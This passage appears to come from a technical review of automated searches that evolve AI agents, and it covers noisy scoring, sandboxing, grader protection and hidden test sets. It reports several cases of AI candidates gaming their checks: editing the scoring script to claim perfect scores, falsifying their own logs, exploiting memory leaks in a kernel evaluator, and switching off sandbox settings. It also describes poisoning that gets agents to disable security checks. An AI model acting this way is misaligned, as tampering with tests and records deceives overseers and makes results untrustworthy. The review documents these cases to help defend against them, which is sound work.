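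To test whether models propose anything useful, Zeng and colleagues had one write 100 skills and tried each skill 16 times on each of ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The best skill succeeded in 57.5 percent of attempts, against an average of 49.2 percent. They take this gap as a sign of real quality, but by the arithmetic above, chance alone could explain it. A score from 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could appear as much as 10 points above the average. The same study includes a better comparison that accounts for chance. With the best skill chosen for each task, the estimated success rate was 61.8 percent, while the same estimate for 100 simulated skills of equal quality was 58.4 percent. The 3.4-point difference is good evidence that some of the skills really helped.

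Common ways of choosing among such skills did no better than a coin flip. Given one attempt by each of two skills, choosing by score picked the better one 49.7 percent of the time. The rules built into two of the search methods used two attempts and were right 48.6 percent of the time. Language models that judged the full record of the attempt were right 45 to 49 percent of the time. This was a severe test because the choice was made separately for each task, using only one or two results. A search that averages over 60 tasks has more evidence.

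Re-scoring complete searches is closer to practice. Two of the methods had scored each of their candidates on Terminal-Bench once, using 18 validation tasks. Zeng and colleagues scored every candidate eight more times on the same tasks. The searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-scoring the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The recorded progress was almost entirely luck, even though each search tried only a handful of candidates.

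Repeat runs of the same method also differed in the true quality of their results. All started from the same text, but by the final round the standard deviation was 2 to 5 points. Across the whole study it ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. Nine papers on such methods report a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor, and none of the 171 results behind that median comes with an estimate of variance. On Terminal-Bench, running each of four methods once would identify the best one 33 percent of the time, versus 25 percent by guessing.

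Some searches reported gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest of these on twelve benchmarks and found that most came from shortcuts in the scoring. The grader released for SpreadsheetBench, for example, treated every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing the computed value instead. All eight runs of one method with the smallest model found this shortcut. On a mathematics benchmark, one stock answer was correct in all 85 questions where it appeared. Adding one sentence to the starting agent's instructions recovered a median of 90 percent of the reported gains. When the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

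The tail argument predicts this pattern. Selection could barely detect legitimate improvements of a few points, but an exploit worth 30 points stood out in every run. After the spreadsheet grader was repaired, writing values instead of formulas still added about 6 points, and only 2 of 12 new searches retained this practice.

Large honest gains also stand out from the noise. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two harness methods improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points, mostly because the starting agent kept only its last two steps in memory and the search removed that limit. The better editing tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine found may be a similar case of one change that helps on most tasks, so the study gives no reason to dismiss that system's 30-point gain as noise. The study's tests of selection also cover only Terminal-Bench, and searches that score programs deterministically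 may inflate the winning score much less.

### Re-scoring, repeating and setting a margin

The least demanding way to correct for luck is to score the finalists again on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang scored both the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the search itself. On average, the bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

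Choosing among finalists reintroduces a little inflation. If five equally good finalists each attempt 200 fresh tasks, the top scorer will appear about 4 points better than it is. The published figure should therefore come from one more test of the winner alone.

Testing on new tasks does not expose an exploit of the scorer. The false gains on SpreadsheetBench and the mathematics benchmark appeared even on test tasks the searches had never seen, because the same faulty grading was used on them. Only a different grader, or someone reading the candidate's outputs, would have revealed the problem.

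Claims about a search method, as opposed to a single agent, require repeat runs. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 3.4 points with 80 percent probability takes about 5 runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. One Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, and at that price 23 runs would cost about half a million dollars. It is usually better to spend first on scoring each result many times. On Terminal-Bench, this would reduce the runs needed from 23 to about 3, because most of the variation there comes from the evaluation rather than the search. The report should give the results of all runs, since the best of eight is itself a selected score.

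The margin for accepting a candidate should be based on measured noise. Scoring the starting agent several times before the search gives a first estimate. For two candidates that each solve about 40 percent of 60 tasks, the score difference has a standard deviation of up to 8.9 points. A child would have to beat its parent by about 15 points for a lead that large to have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the two were equally good. On 200 tasks, about 8 points would be enough.

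The best margin also depends on the changes the model usually proposes. In Hu and Tang's analysis, it equals the average harm done by a proposed change, multiplied by the noise variance and divided by the variance of the true effects. If the average change lowers the score by 2 points, and the standard deviation is 6 points for the noise in a comparison and 5 points for the true effects, the margin should be about 3 points. If the standard deviation of the true effects is only 2 points, the margin should be 18 points, and few changes will pass.

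In complete searches, though, stricter acceptance rules have not helped so far. Hu and Tang compared several with simply keeping whatever scored best, and none improved the final result on held-out items. One standard significance test lost 7 and 12 points of real gain on a task with much room for improvement, because it rejected good changes along with bad ones. Better measurement has somewhat more support. Using 256 items instead of 16 raised final accuracy on that task by 6 to 10 points, but had no clear benefit on school mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues scored each candidate 16 times instead of once, the average result of one method rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent. Under single scoring, a mediocre candidate sometimes scored as high as 80 percent, and no later candidate could beat it.

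The evidence better supports using a margin to test the final claim than applying one in every round. During the search, a team would do better to use its budget for more tasks or repeated scoring. At the end, it should claim an improvement only if the gain on fresh tasks exceeds the noise it has measured.

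## Containing generated agents while they run

To score a candidate, a search has to run a program that a language model has just written and that, in most searches, nobody has read. Containment means deciding in advance what that program can reach, how long it can run and how much it can spend.

### Why every candidate counts as untrusted code

A candidate can do harm without bad intent. It may delete the archive of earlier candidates by using the wrong path when clearing temporary files. It may retry a failing command without a limit, making a paid call to the base model on each attempt. If it installs a missing package from the internet, it also runs code written by an unknown author.

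Such accidents are more likely in an agent search than when a developer tries out one agent, because the search runs dozens of new programs, many of them as broken as the Darwin Gödel Machine candidates that lost the ability to edit code. A fault that doesn't lower the score can also pass from parent to child, so the same careless deletion may happen many times.

Outsiders can also deliberately make an agent unsafe. Shah and Kathrotia warn that instructions planted in an agent's notes or configuration files carry over into later tasks. They report that a few poisoned training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks, such as the one that confirms a web server's identity. The agent then follows those rules on clean tasks.

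### Containers and virtual machines

The first layer is a separate environment for the generated code. A container gives a program its own file system and view of running processes, but shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with the host machine. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, which gives a program inside it fewer ways to reach the host, but it runs somewhat slower and uses more memory.

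Most of the studies ran agents in containers, as Hu and colleagues did, or in an unspecified sandbox. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the sandbox covered self-modification as well as the benchmark tasks, which matters because a parent agent runs shell commands while it edits itself. *Hyperagents* describes Docker containers with a restricted workspace. Documentation for its code, hosted on Mintlify, adds that the program removes the container after each generation, so leftovers from a failed candidate cannot affect the next. It also calls the container "not a complete security boundary" and recommends a dedicated computer or virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.

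The container has to be in place before any generated code runs, which happens before the first benchmark task. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues run quick checks on each new candidate before the full evaluation. The checks import every module of the candidate and run its own test files, for up to 300 seconds per file. Importing a Python module executes its top-level code, so a destructive line could cause damage during these checks. The checks don't start a benchmark container, and the paper does not specify what isolates them. Someone building a similar search should run them in a container too.

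The model that writes the changes also needs limits. Yu and colleagues gave their diagnosing model read-only tools and no access to other runs' files. When a model then edits the candidate, it may write only to the folders assigned to that kind of edit, and the software reverts anything written elsewhere. The tools enforce this rule, so it doesn't depend on the model following a prompt.

### Network access

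An agent usually reaches its base model over the internet, so cutting the connection would stop it from working. One solution is to allow connections only to the model provider. Another is to have a small relay program outside the container forward requests to the model and refuse all others.

Yu and colleagues disabled the network in their evaluation containers. *Hyperagents* reports no general external access, and Zhang and colleagues report limited access for the Darwin Gödel Machine. None of the three safety discussions explains how model calls got through or which addresses remained open. The Mintlify page says misbehaving code in the *Hyperagents* container could still make network requests. This is compatible with the paper if only a few addresses were open, but anyone who sets up the published code should test the restriction.

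Closing the network is inconvenient, because every package a task needs must already be in the container. But it also protects the benchmark, since the real fixes for SWE-bench tasks are online and an agent with a browser or a download command could look them up. By one laboratory's own account, agents under evaluation left their environment in 2026 to reach benchmark answers. Such an incident is a containment failure, and it also makes any resulting score invalid.

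### Credentials

A candidate that can read an API key (the password that lets a program use a paid service) can spend its owner's money and perhaps reach other services. The published instructions for these systems leave users to manage much of this risk. In Hu and colleagues' repository, the setup steps are to create an ordinary Python environment, put an OpenAI key in an environment variable and start the search. They do not include a container, although the paper reports using one. A user who follows these steps without adding a container may be running generated code that can read the key.

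The Darwin Gödel Machine repository requires Docker, but its setup instructions have users store their API keys in a shell startup file, which any program running under the same account can normally read. If Docker reports a permission error, the instructions add the user to the Docker group, which on a standard installation gives the account administrator-level control of the machine. Neither step is unusual for research software, but both make it more important that no generated code runs outside the container.

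Following the Mintlify documentation can expose keys in a less obvious way. The documentation explains that the build copies the whole repository into the container and warns against keeping secrets there. It then recommends storing keys in a .env file listed in .gitignore to prevent accidental publication. Docker does not use .gitignore when it copies files, so the keys end up inside the container with the candidate unless the user also lists the file in .dockerignore or keeps it outside the repository.

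It is safer to keep the key out of the container. The relay that forwards model calls can hold it, so the candidate never needs to see it. Keys can also leak through logs, and Zhang and colleagues committed to removing them from the logs they published.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that a modified agent should never be able to give itself broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. Without this rule, each candidate could widen its access a little without any single change looking alarming. Because the rule compares each child only with its parent, it fails if someone raises the parent's permissions by hand and forgets to lower them again.

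### Limits on time and spending

Zhang and colleagues gave every execution in the sandbox a strict time limit. Yu and colleagues also limited memory and computing power, as did *Hyperagents*. These limits guard against endless loops and against candidates that would take resources other programs on the same machine need.

A time limit does not cap spending, because a candidate can send many requests to a paid model at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run on SWE-bench cost an average of $275 per candidate. A candidate that made ten times as many calls within the same time limit would cost $2,750, and if it also scored well, its children would probably cost as much. A spending limit on the key or a per-candidate budget in the relay would prevent this. The safety accounts of these studies do not mention either kind of cap.

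If a model decides how many candidates to create, that number also needs a limit. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a search that evolves reward programs rather than agent designs. A reward program is code that scores how well a learning agent is doing. One language model plans each generation and chooses how many new reward programs to create. The number of generations was fixed in advance, but total computing varied with population size.

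Time limits can also distort scores. Yu and colleagues found that a few tasks timed out because large software builds were competing for the same processor, and they excluded each such task from the run in which it failed. If a candidate solves 20 of 30 tasks, excluding one of its failures raises its success rate from 66.7 to 69.0 percent. Excluding a task is reasonable when the machine caused the timeout, but a candidate that is too slow should fail the task. Otherwise the search would reward running out of time on hard tasks. The evaluator therefore has to record the cause of each timeout.

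### Logged lineage and rollback

When a faulty change gets through, the researcher needs to find out which candidates inherited it. Zhang and colleagues kept a complete record of code changes and evaluations, partly so that they could return to an earlier version. *Hyperagents* logged and released all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and failures. In *Harmony Harness*, a candidate that fails the quick checks gets one attempt at repair, and if it fails again, the software automatically restores the last valid parent.

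The log has to be somewhere the candidate cannot change it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend append-only storage outside the sandbox. Candidate 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers from its own log, so a record written by the agent's own code is not enough.

Restoring an agent's earlier code may not undo everything it changed. Some agents in *Hyperagents* built a persistent memory to store conclusions and plans for later generations. If a researcher removes a faulty candidate but leaves its notes, the next candidate may read them and make the same change again. Rollback snapshots should therefore include memory and configuration files as well as code. Rollback cannot recover money already spent or data already sent out, so it works best when combined with a closed network and a spending cap.

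### Human review

The studies use "human oversight" to mean quite different things. Hu and colleagues inspected generated code by hand for harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues monitored performance and code changes, but their system evaluated each proposed change without human intervention. A person could therefore notice a dangerous change and stop the search, but nobody had to approve a change before it ran.

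*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) relies mainly on making the agent easy to watch. A web page shows the agent's reasoning, its actions and the helper agents it calls. A second language model, the overseer, watches the agent as it runs and can cancel it on grounds defined in the overseer's prompt. The overseer may be a different model from the agent's, which should make shared mistakes less likely. Robeyns and colleagues consider observation alone clearly inadequate for systems that also update their model weights.

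The Mintlify page suggests starting with five generations or fewer, reading the code changes after each one, and stopping before the next if something looks wrong. This is practical for a small trial, but the first faulty candidate will already have run by the time someone reviews its code. The review can only prevent problems in later generations, so the container has to protect the machine from that first candidate. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could come to change faster than people can audit them.

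### Keeping discovered agents out of use

Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any discovered agent in a real development environment, and they discourage others from using such agents without a sandbox. This is probably their strongest safeguard, since benchmark tasks contain no customer data and nobody depends on the results. It protects people only while the agents stay in the laboratory. *Hyperagents* released one of its best discovered agents, a grader of mathematical proofs, for others to build on. Anyone who downloads such an agent has to decide again which data and systems it can access.

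*Ouroboros* (2026) describes the opposite choice. Its agent changed its own code during months of live contact with people across seven communication channels. Bugs and feedback from ordinary work led to changes to the agent that language models reviewed, and this review replaced isolation as the main check on each change. The paper acknowledges that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. It follows only one lineage, so it shows that such a deployment is possible but not how often one would go wrong.

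### What each study reports

The table shows what each paper reports about safety measures. Where the last column has a gap, the researchers may have had the measure, but readers cannot rely on that.

| Study | Measures reported | Left unsaid in the safety account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems, Hu and colleagues | Containers for all generated code; manual inspection; warnings to users | Network access; handling of keys; limits on time and spending |
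| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | Sandboxes; limits on time and resources; limited network access; lineage with rollback; monitoring; no deployment | Which addresses stayed open; any cap on spending |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Robeyns and colleagues | Web page for watching the agent; a model that can cancel it | How often the overseer stepped in, and how often it was right |
| *Hyperagents* | Docker with a restricted workspace; no general network access; limits on time, memory and computing; released logs; human oversight | How model calls left the container; what people checked, and when; any cap on spending |
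| Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues | Containers with the network off; limits on processor, memory and time; automatic return to the last valid parent | What isolates the quick checks; how model calls got through; any cap on spending |
| Habitats, Bolouri and colleagues | Sandboxed test of each reward program; simulations only; code and traces kept | Type of sandbox; network access; any cap on spending |

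For real-world use, Bolouri and colleagues also require restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval, and reliable ways to halt and roll back. They do not report having applied these conditions in their experiments.

### Warnings and measurements

The repositories for Hu and colleagues' system, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* carry almost the same warning. The software runs untrusted model-written code, which the warning describes as highly unlikely to take overtly malicious actions with the models used, but possibly still destructive. The warning does not limit what the code can do. "Highly unlikely" is also the developers' judgement about particular models, and they give no count to support it. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so their judgement is little help to someone running a search with a current model.

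Most entries in the table describe what the researchers set up. None of the six safety accounts reports how many deletions, runaway loops or forbidden connections the sandbox stopped, so they cannot show which layer was most effective. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, which is reassuring about their runs but doesn't test the sandbox, because a sandbox will appear to work if no agent tries to do anything it should block.

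*Self-Taught Optimizer* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write programs that improve other programs, and counted how often the resulting programs switched off a sandbox setting. Fewer than one in 200 did so, and a warning about the danger did not eliminate the behaviour. The models are long out of date, so the rate is of historical interest. But as with exploits, even a rate that low can make at least one such program likely in a large search. The remedy is to put the setting where generated code cannot change it.

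In the most direct test of such protections, Yu and colleagues ran their search without the evaluation container and without the step that restores protected files. The agent directly targeted the scoring program. This shows that the two protections together mattered, but not how much each contributed. The result also concerns tampering with the score rather than damage to the machine.

### Why a contained candidate can still have a false score

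With all their protections back in place, Yu and colleagues tried a search that gave the proposing model the grader's raw error output and accepted any candidate whose functional pass rate did not fall. The results showed every program working and every attack on it failing. But when the researchers read the winning agent's records, they found that its code was not secure. The score was false even though nothing had escaped the container or rewritten the scorer.

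A sandbox can hide an unsafe design. Suppose a candidate tries to send error reports containing passwords to an outside address. In a container with no network access, the connection fails and the candidate's score may not change, but the same design could leak the passwords as soon as it is put to real use. The container should therefore log every connection, file access and purchase it refuses, and a reviewer should read that log before the candidate becomes a parent or leaves the sandbox.

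## Keeping scoring code out of the candidates' reach

A container protects the machine from a candidate, but it doesn't protect the score if the grading program is inside the container too. The rule for protecting the score is that a candidate may rewrite any part of itself but nothing that scores it. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues let the model replace the whole agent but not write to any file that scores it. *Infinity Machine* similarly separates an editable "genome" from a fixed "kernel". The hard part is deciding what to protect, because a score can depend on things that nobody thinks of as scoring code.

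### Finding everything the score depends on

Designers can list what to protect by tracing the score backwards, from the program that writes it to the files that program reads, then to whatever writes those files, and so on until they reach the work under test. Everything on that path except the work under test needs protection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment on invented tool calls, the path runs from the score to the checking function, then to the log, and then to the candidate's main file. Tracing it before the run would have shown that the candidate wrote the log that determined its score.

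| What to protect | Risk if the candidate can change it | Risk if the candidate can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | It removes or weakens a failing test | It writes code that passes only those tests |
| Task definitions | It swaps hard tasks for easy ones | Small for the task text, which the agent needs anyway |
| Scoring scripts | It reports any score it likes | It learns where the marking is lenient |
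| Logs and their format | It hides what happened | The model imitates the entries |
| Timers | Slow code appears fast | Small |
| Stored answers | A wrong answer matches | It copies the answers |

It is easy to forget to protect the timer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 ways of cheating from public reports about KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. Some submissions replaced the function that reads the clock, or the one that waits for the processor to finish, with a version that does nothing or returns an invented value. File permissions don't prevent this, because a program can make the replacement in memory without changing the timing script on disk. The timer has to run in a separate process from the code it measures. Other submissions moved their work to a second queue on the processor, so that a timer that tracks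 only the first queue can stop before the work is done.

Candidates should also be unable to edit the tests that decide whether they enter the archive, though locking them completely may be impractical. In *Harmony Harness*, the agent's self-tests are part of its editable code. Yu and colleagues point out that the easiest way to pass a failing self-test is to delete it, so their software checks that every named assertion in the parent's self-tests still exists in the child. This catches deletion, but a candidate could still weaken an assertion while keeping its name.

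### A search that could edit its grader

When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the evaluation container and the step that restores protected files, the agent went directly to evaluate.py, the scoring script, and the run then reported 100 percent on every measure. The starting agent had produced working, secure code on fewer than half of the search tasks in either of their main benchmarks. They don't say how many runs they did, so the result shows that the search can do this but not how often. Their searches normally used Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is not among the strongest models, so the shortcut probably doesn't require exceptional ability.

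With the protections on, the software copies the files that define scoring (the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests) before each edit. After the model edits the candidate, the software restores the saved copies, which undoes any change to the grader before the evaluation. The candidate then attempts its tasks in the container, with the network off. The container's image never included the solutions or the held-out tasks, so no command the candidate runs inside the container can find them.

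These measures block different routes to a false score. Restoring the files undoes any tampering that occurred during self-modification, and the container limits what the candidate can reach while it works on a task. Leaving the answers out of the container image prevents copying, and blocking network access stops the candidate from downloading them. None of these measures ensures that the scoring rule is sound, and the false perfect score described earlier arose with all of them in place.

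Silently restoring files erases the evidence that something tried to change them, and it lets a lineage continue after attempted tampering. *Infinity Machine* instead rejects any edit to the agent that changes a protected file by even one byte. If the overwrite was accidental, the good changes in that edit are lost too. A search could restore the files, record the difference, and hold the candidate for review.

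Yu and colleagues also remark that the code of Meta-Harness, a published search system they used for comparison, has no hard constraint protecting the scoring files, so anyone who runs it has to add that protection from outside. Their remark concerns what the code permits and does not show that Meta-Harness reached its published results by tampering.

The rule should also cover helpful repairs. In the AIDE² search, one task's held-out scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. An evolved agent added a small patch that stopped this. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* presents the patch as the system repairing a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems fair, but a candidate was still able to change how its own evaluation ran, and scores from before and after the patch are not strictly comparable. It would be safer for the agent to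 report the fault and for a person to repair the script and re-score the earlier candidates.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's leaked answers

A candidate can also get a false score without changing the evaluator. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer was an evolutionary search over kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, across 250 tasks, and speedups of up to 381 and 147 times for two operations.

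Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, and the company issued a correction within days. In a statement that Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised, made the evaluator more robust and promised a revised paper. It had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run, but removing the cases it had noticed was not enough.

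*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench. The evaluator ran the reference program right before the submitted kernel, so the kernel's output could occupy memory that the reference had just released and that still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the rest was already there. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes the extreme case, in which the kernel requests memory of the right size and returns it without computing anything. The paper traces this trick partly to Sakana's kernel for triangular matrix multiplication, the type of operation for which the company had reported the 147-fold speedup.

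*EvoEngineer* (2025) remeasured the released kernels. The median speedup fell from 1.13x to 0.82x, so the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch, and the number of tasks with any speedup fell from 63 to 22. A new run of the same search with the evaluator fixed reached a median of 1.10x and sped up 49 tasks. The search method could therefore find real improvements on many more tasks than the released kernels achieved. The faulty evaluator had probably led it to keep kernels that only appeared faster instead of ones that were.

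The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports further problems that protecting the evaluator would not have solved. The researchers ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks, and its average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times once they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some tasks had outputs that barely varied between random inputs, and others contained redundant operations that a kernel could skip. Their replacement benchmark checks each kernel under several starting conditions and times it in more than one way.

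### Read protection and write protection

An agent never needs to change its grader, so write protection can be absolute. Read protection has to cover memory as well as files. In the AI CUDA Engineer's memory exploit, the kernel left the evaluator unchanged but could read the reference program's output from memory. Running the reference program in a separate process, or overwriting its output before the kernel started, would have prevented this.

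Hiding the scoring rule completely is harder, because agents need to know the task and can learn from its errors. Hiding it also gives only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues saw less gaming when the checking functions were hidden, but candidate 114 still got its false score.

*Infinity Machine* shows that agents can exploit a lenient scoring rule even with write protection in place. In one task, agents had to find the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, with the score based on the number of parameters. One agent got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by turning four of the network's weights into constants in the code, which the scorer did not count. Another agent was searching telescope data for dips in starlight caused by planets. It noted that the scorer did not cap the credit for single dips or pairs of dips, then claimed 240 single dips and 39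 pairs. The developer saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, though he did not check the records systematically.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because agents that can see a checker sometimes find its faults. On a circuit-routing task in *Infinity Machine*, two agents reported that their practice checker contained unfilled placeholders and crashed. A reasonable compromise is to give agents a practice copy of the checker and keep the scoring copy, the stored answers and any hidden tests out of their reach. Stored answers are the easiest to protect, because a candidate has no legitimate use for them and its environment can omit them entirely.

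### Recording tool calls outside the candidate

Locking the scoring files would not have stopped candidate 114, because the candidate removed markers that its own main file wrote. Locking that file too would have protected the markers, but it would also have frozen the code that manages the agent's exchange with the model, which the search is meant to improve. It is better to move the recording out of that file.

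*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) starts from an agent based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. The agent may rewrite its whole repository, including its instructions and tools, but the loop that sends messages to the model and executes its tool calls runs in a fixed program outside that repository. The agent starts this loop by calling one function. The fixed program records the model's reasoning, each tool call and its outcome, and later agents can read these records but not change them. It also limits model calls and tool use across the whole run, so an agent cannot reset the limits by restarting the loop.

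With this arrangement, candidate 114's new log format would have affected only the agent's own notes. A checker could compare the text the model wrote with the external record. If the text described a test run with no matching call in the record, the model had invented the run, whatever markers the candidate used.

The drawback is that the search can no longer improve the loop itself. Agents still improved in *SelfSearch*. The final agent from one search raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8 to 55.1 percent with one family of models, and the final agent from a second search went from 65.2 to 73.0 percent with another. However, Yang and colleagues did not score candidates on tasks during the search, so nothing rewarded an agent for falsifying its records. Their experiments show that the design is workable, but don't test it under the pressure that produced candidate 114.

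A search needs a record made outside the agent if its score depends on how the agent behaved, for example whether it ran its tests or obeyed a restriction. *Harmony Harness* doesn't need one for its task scores, even though the code that calls the model is part of the editable agent, because the evaluator runs tests and attacks on the finished program and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work.

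Even then, the record may contain false results. The agents in *SelfSearch* can rewrite their tools, so one could create a test-running tool that returns "all passed" without running anything. The fixed program would record a genuine call with a false result. Logging the commands that run in the container would expose this. If the search uses a relay to forward model calls, the relay could also keep its own copy of every exchange. The scorer should treat a missing or unreadable record as a failed run, which the check that candidate 114 defeated did not do.

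### Testing the lock before a run

A team can test these protections before starting a search, at little cost compared with the search itself.

1. Score several solutions of known quality, including a wrong one and an empty one, and check that the better ones score higher. *Infinity Machine* checked known cases before each of its autonomous runs but missed a scale that ran backwards. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. A design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455, while a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.
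2. Write a small hostile candidate for each row of the table above. One edits the scoring script, another deletes a test, and others change the log format, replace the clock or look for the stored answers. Send each through the whole loop, including the self-editing step, and confirm that its score doesn't rise and that the log shows the attempt.
3. Turn off each protection in turn, in a disposable copy of the system, and repeat the attack it is meant to stop. If the attack still fails, either another layer is blocking it or the attack itself doesn't work, and the earlier pass proved little. This would also separate the effects of the container and the file restoration, which Yu and colleagues removed together.
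4. Ask a model that has no part in the search to find other attacks. In *Infinity Machine*, a separate agent tried to construct invalid solutions that the scorer would accept, and the software replayed each one. The scorer with the reversed scale rejected all 23 attacks against it, so this step cannot replace the first.
5. Keep the attacks and rerun them after every change to the evaluator. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* uses a fixed collection of hostile kernels in this way, scoring the same kernels against each version of the defences.

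## Selecting on hidden tests

A locked scorer can still give a false result if a candidate has learned the tasks it is scored on. An agent that stores the answers to 60 search tasks will pass them, and so will one whose habits happen to suit those tasks. The usual remedy is to select candidates by their results on hidden tasks, which neither the candidates nor the model rewriting them can see. Each selection makes the hidden tasks a slightly less reliable test, so a search needs a separate set of tasks for the final measurement.

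### Three sets of tasks

| Set | What the proposing model sees | What the results decide | How long it stays reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback tasks | Task text, logs, errors and scores | What to change next | It is unreliable from the start as a measure of the winner |
| Selection tasks | An overall score at most | Which candidates survive | It wears out as decisions accumulate |
| Final tasks | Nothing | The published result | One use |

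If a team changes the search because it dislikes the final result, then tests again on the same tasks, those tasks have become selection tasks and the team needs new tasks for the final test.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) applies the three-way split to an agent that enters machine-learning competitions. The agent trains its models on 80 percent of the labelled data. Another 10 percent guides the search, and the agent sees its score on that part but not the labels. The last 10 percent is used only to choose the submission after the search, and the submission is then scored on the competition's own test data. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled data is never used for training.

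Other studies of agent search divide their tasks differently. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses two sets, for example 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks during the search and 200 others for the final evaluation. The published score therefore comes from tasks the search did not use, but the search still compares candidates on the same tasks that guide it. *VERSE* (2026) has three separate sets and adds a fourth test of 107 tasks, only 20 of them in Python. These tasks were released in July 2026 and are newer than any in the other three sets, so they are also less likely to have appeared in the base model's training data.

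*VERSE* notes that many searches report their results on the same benchmark they searched on. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, show how misleading this can be. They ran one search method for five rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the benchmark's tests as feedback. Averaged over three models, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, the search reached 79.0 percent, while the unchanged starting agent reached 82.0 percent. Keeping any attempt that passes uses the tests as an answer key, so nobody would get 82.0 percent in practice. But a search can seem to gain ten points or more on its own tasks just from repeated attempts. The improvements carried over only to a limited extent to tasks left out of the search.

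### Why a hidden set wears out

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 hidden tasks. Each rewrite adds a quirk that has no general use but flips the result on one randomly chosen task, from failure to success or the reverse. If the search keeps every rewrite that raises the hidden score, then after trying 80 rewrites the agent will solve about 78 of the 100 tasks, but still only half of any new ones. This can happen even if the model proposing the rewrites never sees a task or a score, because keeping only the rewrites that raise the hidden score fits the agent to those tasks.

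The best of 80 independent candidates, each with an even chance on every task, would appear to solve only about 62 tasks. The lineage's score is more inflated because its candidates inherit quirks from their ancestors, as they would inherit an exploit. These figures are only illustrative, since real rewrites change more than one result and agents vary from run to run. Still, they suggest using the selection tasks only once, at the end, so that no candidate descends from a choice made on them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues take this easy precaution.

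Statisticians encountered this problem before anyone ran agent searches. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that an analyst who repeatedly tests on a holdout set, choosing each new hypothesis based on the last result, can easily overfit to it. The paper gives an algorithm that provably avoids this for a large number of hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts the limit of this protection at a number of bad hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout's size, so twice as many hidden tasks would allow about four times as many failures. Agent searches tend to have few tasks and many failed candidates, so they are unlikely to benefit much.

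In practice, repeated selection on hidden tests may lead to overfitting more slowly than the theory allows. Earlier work on competition agents found that results got worse when the search ran longer, and attributed this to overfitting. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues used fixed data splits and moved scoring outside the agent, performance kept improving, from an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data. This is encouraging for searches of similar length, but the result concerns solutions to competition problems, and agent designs might overfit their selection tasks more or less readily.

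Hidden tests also wear out faster when each evaluation reveals more. After every round, *VERSE* gives its proposing model the overall accuracy on the selection tasks and the identifiers of those that the latest edit fixed or broke. This helps the model learn from its mistakes, but it also lets the model work on hidden tasks one at a time. An agent that sees only a score can do the same if it can submit often, by changing one answer and checking whether the score moves. The AI company Anthropic removed all labels from the sandbox of an automated research agent and returned only scores from a remote program. Allowing unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed the hacks only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. At any practical cap, the agent rationed its submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

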